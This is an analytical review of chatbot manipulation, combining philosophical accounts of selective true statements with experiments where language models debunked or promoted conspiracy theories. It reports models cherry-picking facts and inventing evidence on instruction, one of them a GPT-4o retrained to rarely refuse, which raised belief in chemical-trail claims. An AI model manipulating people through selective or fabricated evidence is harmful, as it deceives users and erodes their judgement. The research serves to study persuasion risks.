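Klenk's own counterexample is a website owner who uses automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors different page designs and adopts the one that sells most. The winning design may be full of tricks. The owner wanted sales and never looked at how the page produced them, so the owner did not intend to trick anyone. Yet the visitors seem to be in the same position as if the owner had designed each trick by hand.

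The resident is in two faulty mental states: she believes she heard a fair sample of the evidence, and she is 97% confident when the evidence as a whole supports 50%. Whoever instructed the chatbot manipulated her if they meant to produce either state. But suppose the council's campaign team wrote the instructions and sincerely thinks 97% is about right. Then, by their standards, her confidence is not a mistake. They would still be tricking her if they wanted her to think the sample was fair, but they may never have thought about what she would assume.

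### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation depends on why the influencer chose a particular means. An influencer manipulates when they aim to be effective but their choice of means isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. A fraudster who uses AI to write a text message from a "child in distress" wants the parent's money and will use whatever gets it. The account also covers the website owner, who had a goal and didn't care whether the design gave visitors any reason to buy. Such manipulation can be very carefully planned, because the manipulator need only be indifferent to revealing reasons.

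One counterexample to the indifference account comes from Klenk's own paper. Following Noggle, Klenk uses dressing up for a job interview to show that influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion and still not be manipulation. But the candidate chose the suit because it makes a good impression, and only rarely because it reveals a reason to hire her. On the indifference account, she seems to be manipulating the panel, which is hard to believe. Klenk could reply that the suit shows she takes the job seriously, but if that counts as revealing a reason, almost any effective influence might count as non-manipulative.

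He admits other difficulties. Philosophers still have to say what revealing reasons involves, and investigators need some sign that indifference explains a choice. Everything a generative model writes might also count as manipulative, because predicting text isn't the same as aiming to reveal reasons. The concept would then be useless for telling good uses from bad ones. If informing people is part of a chatbot's function, as Williams and Bayne suggest, this risk would be smaller, at least for chatbots whose developers train them to be accurate.

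Klenk tentatively suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This is easy to try with the resident's chatbot, by giving the same model the same question with instructions to help her understand the issue. If it then mentioned the lost trade as well as the clean air, the original five facts were chosen for their effect. If it still gave five favourable facts, the cause might be a gap in its knowledge. The first chatbot is at fault on this account, but a defence lawyer who tells a jury only what helps her client also seems to be, and most people would say she is doing her job.

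Each account misses something, and one response is to combine them. Kenton and colleagues did this for language models, counting an influence as manipulative if it bypasses someone's reason, tricks them or pressures them. Klenk objects that a combined definition wrongly flags every case that any of its parts wrongly flags, and that different kinds of manipulation call for different remedies. For example, a disclaimer might deal with a hidden aim but would do little about a guilt trip.

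### If the chatbot intends nothing

The definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* requires an intention, and so does Noggle's account. An account based on bypassing reason might not, since it could simply describe what happens in the listener, whoever or whatever caused it. Klenk's account requires an aim, but the aim can be functional, as when a "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position, as Carroll and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). She holds that a manipulator must intend to achieve some end and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate.

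If chatbots have no intentions, then on the stricter accounts they can't manipulate anyone, though the people behind them may still be responsible. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, so the people who deploy it are the ones persuading. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a legal argument for attributing intention to an AI system based on its designers, the product's purpose, the user or the system's foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects is closer to a test of negligence than of intention, and would cover many more cases.

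Looking for a responsible person works well if the campaign team told the chatbot to promote the charge, but badly if nobody did. Suppose the developers trained the chatbot on users' ratings, users preferred confident answers to balanced ones, and the chatbot began to leave out opposing facts. The resident still reaches 97%. On Noggle's account there is no manipulator, but on Klenk's and Baron's there might be, since the developers pursued high ratings and may have been careless about what earned them.

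Another option is to define intention without reference to a mind. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a more detailed definition, under which the system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. They warn that some of these conditions are hard to check without knowing what the system is optimising for. For a chatbot trained in several stages for several purposes, it may not be clear what "benefit" means.

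Researchers could also leave intention out of the definition, as El-Sayed and colleagues do when they define manipulative outputs partly by their likely effect on a listener's decision-making. Jones and Bergen see a drawback in this. Random errors and systematic slants can both mislead people, but only a slant responds to rewards or instructions, and a malicious operator could exploit it. They therefore reserve "strategic deception" for deception that varies with incentives or instructions. The same idea applies to the selective use of true statements. An experimenter can change a chatbot's instructions and check whether its selection changes, without settling whether it has a mind.

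The transcript alone would not be enough to tell whether the chatbot was manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Likewise, the chatbot's five sentences would be an exemplary answer if they stated all the relevant facts.

### Harm in the process and in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that persuasion can cause. Outcome harm comes from what people believe or do as a result, and process harm comes from a method of influence that damages their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. On this view, manipulation always involves some process harm, even if it fails or benefits the victim. Rational persuasion involves none, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might use sound arguments to persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the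 child is allergic to an ingredient.

The distinction is useful to developers because outcomes vary widely between people. Encouraging users to count calories helps some and endangers those who are already underweight, but a developer can look for threats or invented authority without knowing who the user is. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

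In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy should be tested empirically. If they are right, process harm may still wrong the person, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot reduces someone's autonomy whenever it uses a manipulative technique.

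The five facts fit both of El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. Offering relevant facts is characteristic of rational persuasion, but the paper also lists cherry-picking as a mechanism of harmful persuasion, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. El-Sayed and colleagues rank cherry-picking among the mechanisms with an intermediate risk of process harm, below deception. They note that many real exchanges mix the two kinds of persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence and also shames a client about his body. But the coach's evidence and insults are separate remarks, whereas none of the five facts can be singled out as the manipulative one.

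The outcome harm depends on what the resident does next. If she only enjoys agreeing with the council, there may be none. But suppose she bets £30 to win £1 that the charge will do good. The bet looks slightly favourable at 97%, but the evidence supports only 50%, at which she should expect to lose £14.50. If the charge happens to work, she ends up £1 better off, even though the chatbot treated her no better.

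### Wronging someone with good reasons

The chatbot could also meet a strict definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which McKenna discusses in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025). On their definition, one person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if she causes the change only by giving reasons, he changes because he recognises some of those reasons, and she intends all of this. The resident's case meets every condition if we treat the campaign team as the persuader.

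McKenna thinks such persuasion can still be manipulative. A historian might adopt the plain style of a person setting out the facts while presenting a highly selective subset of them. He calls her clearly manipulative, even if she is also engaged in rational persuasion. He also thinks a persuader can act wrongly even when the other person changes their mind rationally. His example, from George Tsai, is a father who bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them. But because they come from her father, at that moment and in that quantity, they put pressure on her that the reasons alone would not, and make the decision less her own. A chatbot has no parental authority, but it can produce just as many arguments.

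Breakey gives the most detailed account of how true statements can manipulate. He imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead Bob into rejecting her strongly pro-choice view, so she keeps quiet about them. According to Breakey this is "rational manipulation", which has five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
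2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob agreed to a discussion, and presumably would not have agreed to one in which she filtered the evidence. Her strategy works only as long as he doesn't know about it. She also treats his judgement as something to work around, and takes over a decision that was his to make. He might have found a flaw in her position if she had shown him the evidence she left out.

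A belief produced this way is also fragile. If the resident, now at 32 to 1 in favour, read a leaflet listing all ten opposing facts, she would halve her odds ten times and end up at 1 to 32, or about 3%. Full information would have kept her at 50%. She would probably also resent the chatbot, and might ignore the five favourable facts it had not yet mentioned.

The obvious defence of rational manipulation is that true beliefs matter, perhaps a great deal if the subject is a vaccine. Breakey allows that rare and urgent cases might justify it, but points out that people don't usually think good consequences entitle them to override someone's consent. Persuaders are also prone to overrate their own judgement. The campaign example illustrates this, because nobody who weighed all twenty facts correctly could think the evidence justified confidence in the charge. A team that meets Breakey's second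 condition has therefore misjudged the evidence, and its selection of facts prevents the resident from correcting the mistake. A team that knows the evidence is evenly balanced and hides half of it isn't rationally manipulating her in Breakey's sense, but that hardly makes its conduct better.

The fifth condition excuses much ordinary advocacy. Jurors know that lawyers leave things out, and customers expect the same of salespeople. A persuader with little time may also stick to what she considers the strongest points, though this excuse is weaker in a long discussion. For Breakey, the hard cases are those where expectations conflict, as when someone buys a car from a best friend who sells cars. A general-purpose chatbot seems to be another hard case. Its users mostly treat it as a source of information, and it has room to mention the other side, but an operator's hidden instructions can turn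 it into an advocate without changing its manner.

### The marketplace of arguments

If the resident also heard the five opposing facts her neighbour heard, her odds would return to 1 to 1, so competition between partisan speakers can correct for what each leaves out. McKenna's main worry in *Sophistry on steroids?* is that AI could weaken this correction. He grants that someone who changes her mind because a chatbot gave her good arguments may be perfectly rational. But people can't think of every argument themselves, so they depend on a "marketplace of arguments" supplied by friends, universities, the media and campaigners. They need it to offer something like a representative sample, including the central arguments on every side.

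Producing and spreading arguments used to take time and labour. AI removes much of that constraint, but only a few companies have the money and skills to build the most capable models. McKenna concludes that a small number of actors could dominate the supply of arguments and so determine which ones most people meet. They need not be malicious or unusually persuasive, because they might skew the supply by quantity alone while sincerely promoting what they take to be the truth. On the example's assumptions, even a mild skew matters, since someone who hears six favourable facts and four opposing ones, and takes them for a fair sample, reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

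A sceptic can point out that the companies that build models don't usually decide which side a model argues for. McKenna notes that a chatbot will argue for or against eating meat, depending on the request, and he compares it to the ancient Sophists, who taught people to argue for whatever conclusion they liked. Cheap arguments on request might help a small residents' group as much as a council, and give the market a wider range of arguments than before. The danger then depends on who can afford to put arguments in front of people, and on the limits and defaults that developers build in. McKenna shows that these actors would have the power to distort the market, but not that they have done so.

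There is also no agreed way to tell when the market is balanced. The town example simply stipulates that there are ten facts on each side. In a real dispute, the campaigners would disagree about which facts are relevant and how much each one counts, so they would also disagree about which sample is fair. McKenna expects the same disagreement over any rule for the ethical use of persuasive AI. If a health service used a chatbot to encourage vaccination, people would see it as a public service or as propaganda depending on whether they thought the vaccine's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks or the reverse.

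## Experiments in which chatbots argue against false beliefs

In the best-known experiments on persuasion by chatbots, the chatbot argued only one side. Researchers found people who believed a conspiracy theory and told the chatbot to talk them out of it. Arguing one side is less troubling here than in the dispute over the traffic charge, because the evidence on a subject such as the moon landings is not evenly balanced. Conspiracy beliefs also have a reputation for being immovable. Many psychologists have held that people adopt these beliefs to meet a need, such as a need for certainty or control. If that were the only reason, evidence would do little to change their minds.

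### The 2024 experiments and their correction

Costello and colleagues reported two main experiments in 2024, with a total of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo than among people who discussed a neutral topic with it. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the controls. Participants in the first experiment had just rated fifteen famous conspiracy theories, which might have suggested ideas to them, so the researchers left that list out of the second experiment, where the effect was 12.3 points.

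The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the old ratings. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had returned fully to their old ratings, the effect would still be 12.7 points. Average belief in the fifteen famous theories also fell by about 3 points, although the chatbot had discussed only one theory with each person, while it rose by 1.6 points among the controls. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims the model made in a sample of the conversations, and judged 127 true and one misleading.

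In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had told the journal that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026 the authors added corrected files to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected analysis covers 2,044 believers with complete ratings, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The point estimates given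 above come from the original article and may shift a little, but the main result seems to hold.

Later trials have extended this work to other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a study for the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Their report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that conversations with the chatbot reduced belief in these theories.

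Chatbots also seem to do better than most earlier attempts at debunking. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled 56 samples and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across all kinds of intervention. The two chatbot experiments from 2024 gave effects of 1.15 and 0.79. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because admitting only people in the upper half of the scale inflates the standardised effect. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 12.3 points would be about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still three times the pooled average. Few of the pooled studies used chatbots, and most measured belief only immediately after the intervention. Stasielowicz found that checking the specific claims in a theory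 tended to work better than teaching general scepticism.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

None of this explains why belief fell. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used the 2024 conversation as a baseline, changed one feature of the procedure at a time, and randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions. The intervals in the table show the range of average falls in belief reasonably compatible with each group's ratings.

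| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Told the model to inform and not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Told the model to be as brief as possible | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
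| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

These results count against several possible explanations for the moon-landing believer's lower rating. Belief fell at least as far with the brief version, which used about half as many words, so long answers weren't wearing people down. Calling the exchange a debate didn't put people back on their guard. And if people had only conceded a detail like the waving flag, their belief in a statement that left out such details should have fallen less than it did.

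The order of the questions made little difference either. In *Just the Facts*, people who gave their first rating before setting out their evidence started only 2 points higher than the baseline group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The order could have mattered because reflection alone can soften a belief. In another team's experiment, which Brewminate republished, people became less sure of a conspiracy theory after researchers asked them to reflect on it, with or without a chatbot.

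Only the ban on evidence and reasoning made a large difference. Under this ban, the model still told people that their theory was false, as instructed, but then used analogies, stories and feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about thirteen in the other versions.

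This is the best evidence so far that belief in these conversations is sensitive to reasons. People were randomly assigned to two groups, and both groups talked to the same model under the same description. The model was equally warm towards both, judging by GPT-4o's ratings of its opening messages. Without evidence and argument, belief fell only about a third as far. In the version that only informed people, the model kept its facts but dropped much of its rapport-building, and belief fell about as far as when it used both.

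Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion. These eight groups had no control group, and in the companion experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about something irrelevant. An earlier abstract by Costello and colleagues described the version without evidence as having no effect, but in the current analysis belief fell slightly, by an amount that chance is unlikely to explain.

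The groups were also fairly small, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. Friendliness or length might therefore still have a modest effect. The instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations, precision and reasoning, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which of these mattered.

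GPT-4o scored each opening message on sixteen persuasive strategies, which a statistical analysis grouped into five families. Each standard deviation increase in facts and rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and each standard deviation increase in sources and expert opinion with a further 3.2-point fall. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger falls. The earlier abstract had named reasoning as the only strategy that significantly explained the change. The result for expert opinion complicates that account a little, since a person who gives up a theory because experts reject it is relying partly on trust.

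This kind of analysis, called mediation analysis, is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the strategies were not assigned at random within each version. The model's replies depended on what each person had written, so a believer who made a precise, checkable claim probably received more facts in reply, and may also have been more willing to give up the claim. The instruction to avoid evidence, by contrast, did not depend on what people had written.

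Participants' own explanations of why they changed their minds are even weaker evidence. Those whose ratings had fallen mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic. But people often can't tell what changed their minds, and "it had good evidence" is a more flattering explanation than "it was nice to me". The researchers also asked them what they had found persuasive about the chatbot's comments, which assumes that something in the comments had persuaded them.

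If evidence is what changes people's minds, those more willing to revise their beliefs should change them more. Costello and colleagues checked this in data from the first 2024 experiment and found that beliefs shifted by about 3.7 points more for each standard deviation on a scale of open-minded thinking. But participants filled in that scale about twelve days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

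The companion experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether people needed a conversation at all. Some participants got a single message that addressed their stated reasons, and they couldn't reply. This produced an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Denis values conversation because each reply can respond to the listener's latest objection, but the back-and-forth accounted for an estimated fifth of the effect here, and possibly for none of it or as much as two-fifths. Answerability can't explain most of the change either, since the people who got a single message couldn't challenge the chatbot. A well-informed person who had read the participants' reasons might have done nearly as well by writing them a letter.

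### Who seems to be speaking

The moon-landing believer might also have deferred to the chatbot because it was a computer. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by having 955 people each hold a two-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some people they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". Separately, they varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference to how much belief fell. Belief fell by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory, and by 5 among people who discussed some other poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one.

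Of the participants told they were talking with an expert, 45% later wrote something that showed they took the expert for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the suspicious participants didn't change the result. A more serious limitation is that "AI" and "expert" both suggest a well-informed source. The experiment therefore shows that the arguments' effect doesn't depend on people thinking a machine produced them, but not that people would accept the same arguments from someone they considered ignorant or dishonest.

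People who distrust AI would probably be slower to change their minds. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the persuasive effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, although it was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who came to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further than Boissin and colleagues and conclude that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are talking with an AI.

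None of this is evidence that people don't respond to reasons. The resident who heard five facts in favour of the traffic charge should have given them less weight if she suspected that the chatbot was choosing them to sway her. A listener who considers only the arguments and never their source is easier to mislead with selected facts.

### Conspiracy theories about last week's news

Language models are well equipped to argue against old conspiracy theories because they have learned from decades of rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, chose events for which hardly any rebuttals existed. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attack, and another about a week after a gunman killed the political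 activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 people who held such views about the killing. Participants discussed their suspicions with one of Google's Gemini models, discussed cats and dogs with it, or read a list of fifteen checked facts about the event.

In both experiments, belief fell about 7 points further after the conversation about the event than after the one about pets, and about 6 points further than after the list. The list was the same for everyone, while the chatbot could address each person's suspicions. But the chatbot was also trying to persuade, and had at least five rounds to do it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring the answers.

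When the first experiment began, the public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who had shot at Trump. The share of Gemini's sentences that used facts and logic was about 10 percentage points lower than in conversations about classic conspiracy theories. More of its sentences stressed how little anyone knew yet, recommended reliable sources or asked questions. Investigators had released more information by the time of the Kirk conversations, and Gemini's methods in those were much closer to the usual ones.

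The Trump result can be reconciled with the finding that chatbots lose most of their effect without evidence. The instructions in *Just the Facts* ruled out reasoning as well as facts, whereas Gemini was still reasoning. "Nobody has produced evidence of a plot" is a good reason to be less confident that there was one, even when nobody can say what happened instead. So arguments about the state of the evidence, and not only facts, may change people's minds.

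Participants' trust in the official explanation fits this reading, since it varied roughly as it would if they were following the evidence. After the Trump conversations, they were less sure of a conspiracy but not significantly more trusting of the official account, which barely existed at the time. After the Kirk conversations, trust in the official account was 5 points higher than among people who had talked about pets. However, this compares only two events, which differed in many other ways.

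### What a rating leaves out

Most of these results are ratings that people gave within minutes of the conversation. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that this approach defines persuasion too narrowly, treating the conversation as a stimulus and the rating as a response while ignoring how people make sense of the chatbot. In the public transcripts of the 2024 experiments, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Wardle and colleagues argue that if such impressions decide whether people listen, researchers may be crediting the arguments with an effect that depends on the participant's relationship with the chatbot.

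Another worry is that a conversation could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, which an average would hide. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports on visitors to DebunkBot, a public website that offered the same kind of conversation. After it, 61% were less certain of their theory and 17% were more certain. These figures give some reason to investigate, but the visitors had chosen to come, some were plainly joking, and there was no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 17% became more certain because of the conversation.

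The trials can answer part of this criticism. Random assignment spread people's existing impressions of chatbots evenly between the version with evidence and the version without, so those impressions can't explain why belief fell so much further in one than in the other. Transcripts show how a resistant participant talked, but not what the same person would have believed after a different conversation. The most committed believers also changed their minds somewhat. In the companion experiment to the table above, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important to their view of the world, and 14.7 among everyone else.

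Costello and colleagues' two-month follow-up in 2024 is the best evidence that they captured more than a passing mood. In the second experiment of that year, participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but the researchers detected no drop in their willingness to join a protest supporting it.

Follow-ups to the experiments on the two newer events had less consistent results. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had discussed the first attack with the chatbot were less likely to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower a month later, but the difference was smaller and no longer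 statistically significant after Costello and colleagues adjusted for which participants had come back.

Wardle and colleagues are right about behaviour. Saying that you intend to unfollow an account takes no effort, and none of these researchers observed what participants went on to read, share or tell their friends.

### The chatbot always had the better case

In all these experiments the chatbot argued against a belief the participant held, and that belief was nearly always false or poorly supported. Someone who can tell good evidence from bad would come away less convinced of it, but so would someone who gives way to any specific, well-organised argument. Removing the evidence from the chatbot's argument doesn't distinguish these two people, because neither has much reason to change their mind when the chatbot offers almost no case. The experiments show that people changed their minds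 more in response to a good case than to an empty one, which is only part of what sensitivity to reasons requires. No group heard a bad case made with equal skill.

In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants happened to name a conspiracy that really occurred, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments in mind control. Costello and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot reduced these participants' belief, and the difference from the other participants was statistically significant. This might show discernment, but the group had only about 26 people, and the estimate for them was compatible with anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may also have produced weaker arguments against something its training data confirmed, in which case the result would reflect the model's training rather than the participants' discernment.

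The website's prompt left the model little room for such judgement. It described the visitor's belief as "epistemically fraught" and instructed the model to persuade them to abandon it. When Dollman tried the site with the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute, the model argued against that too.

In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk. Only seven of these were with participants who counted as conspiracy believers, too few to show whether people noticed the error. To test whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one, researchers have to instruct the chatbot to argue for the false side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a chatbot with those instructions can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as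 lower it.

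## Experiments in which chatbots argue for whichever side they are given

Costello and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, and so could be persuaded either way. Chatbots then argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false and 2% as true. If good arguments change beliefs more than bad ones do, the chatbots should have been more persuasive when they argued against the theories.

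### Both sides of the same theory

Participants started between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 belief scale. In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it was on. The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

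OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting the theory, which it tried to do in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant initially rated their belief that the government spreads chemical trails to control behaviour at 49. GPT-4o agreed with the claim and supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99.

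These experiments had no control group. In *Just the Facts*, however, ratings fell only slightly without persuasion. If the same happened here, debunking was slightly less effective than it looks.

The averages hide a difference in how many people changed their minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage when people make such large changes. But part of the difference could come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55, with more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

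Participants in the first two experiments also rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In the first, they scored the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it told them more that was new to them. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. The debunking chatbot had the less welcome job of telling people that a theory they found half-plausible was wrong. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot was rated slightly higher. They don't explain the reversal. It is safer to conclude that people didn't penalize the misleading chatbot than that they preferred it.

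### Limiting the chatbot to true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, where before it had been allowed to invent evidence. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was instructed to promote the theory but didn't. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when the model did promote the theory, the effect was about 64% of what the same model achieved when it could make things up.

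This is some evidence that people respond to the strength of the case they are given. A false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so a chatbot limited to true claims had a weaker case for it and moved listeners less. Without that limit, the chatbot could invent evidence that would have been strong if real, and it moved listeners as far as when it argued for the truth. Participants apparently noticed when a case had little evidence, but not when the evidence was invented. However, the chatbots with and without the limit were tested in separate experiments, and the third sample was about eleven years younger on average, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one within each experiment.

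The model could still mislead people with true claims by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the chatbot did when it gave a resident five true facts about a traffic charge. Even in the quarter of conversations promoting the belief that had the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models with their developers' usual safeguards and again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models mostly complied.

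| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

By contrast, when the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a model that favours the truth, even if the people talking to it don't reliably do so. The table also shows no sign that lying more makes a model more persuasive. Claude made up far less than Gemini or Grok and raised belief at least as much, although the three models differ in many other ways.

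### Taking it back, and passing it on

Because they had an ethical duty to undo the harm, the researchers told participants in the promoting groups that the chatbot might have used false information, then had GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemical trails had reached 99 finished at 10.

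Someone who believes something because of certain evidence should stop believing it on learning that the evidence was invented, so participants' response to the correction counts in their favour. But they might have been agreeing with whichever confident speaker they had heard last. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the debunking case also had the corrective conversation, and the debunking effect remained. This doesn't quite rule out that explanation, because the correcting chatbot was told only to rebut false claims and so was unlikely to argue for the theory. The correction also came within minutes, whereas outside an experiment someone might repeat an invented fact for months before anybody contradicted it.

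In the fourth experiment, debunking changed what people would share much more than promotion did. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Debunking cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one against it by 22.2. When promoting the theory, Claude and Grok each increased the share who would publish a supporting post by just under 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini made no clear difference.

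Beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions, so belief change doesn't explain the gap, which appeared even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims they will have to stand behind in public, because spreading falsehoods damages their reputation. If so, a private rating of 80 may be more tentative than it looks. But the posts were imaginary, and people may have been happier to publish the respectable view because they know conspiracy theories are disreputable, whatever the evidence.

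### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Nearly all the theories in those experiments were false, but on most political questions both sides have some merit. The largest experiments so far deal with such questions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The researchers varied the model and its instructions to find out what made the conversations more persuasive.

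| What the researchers changed or compared | Difference in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of one from August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, with open-source models | +2.3 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, with developers' own leading models | +0.6 |
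| An instruction to provide facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

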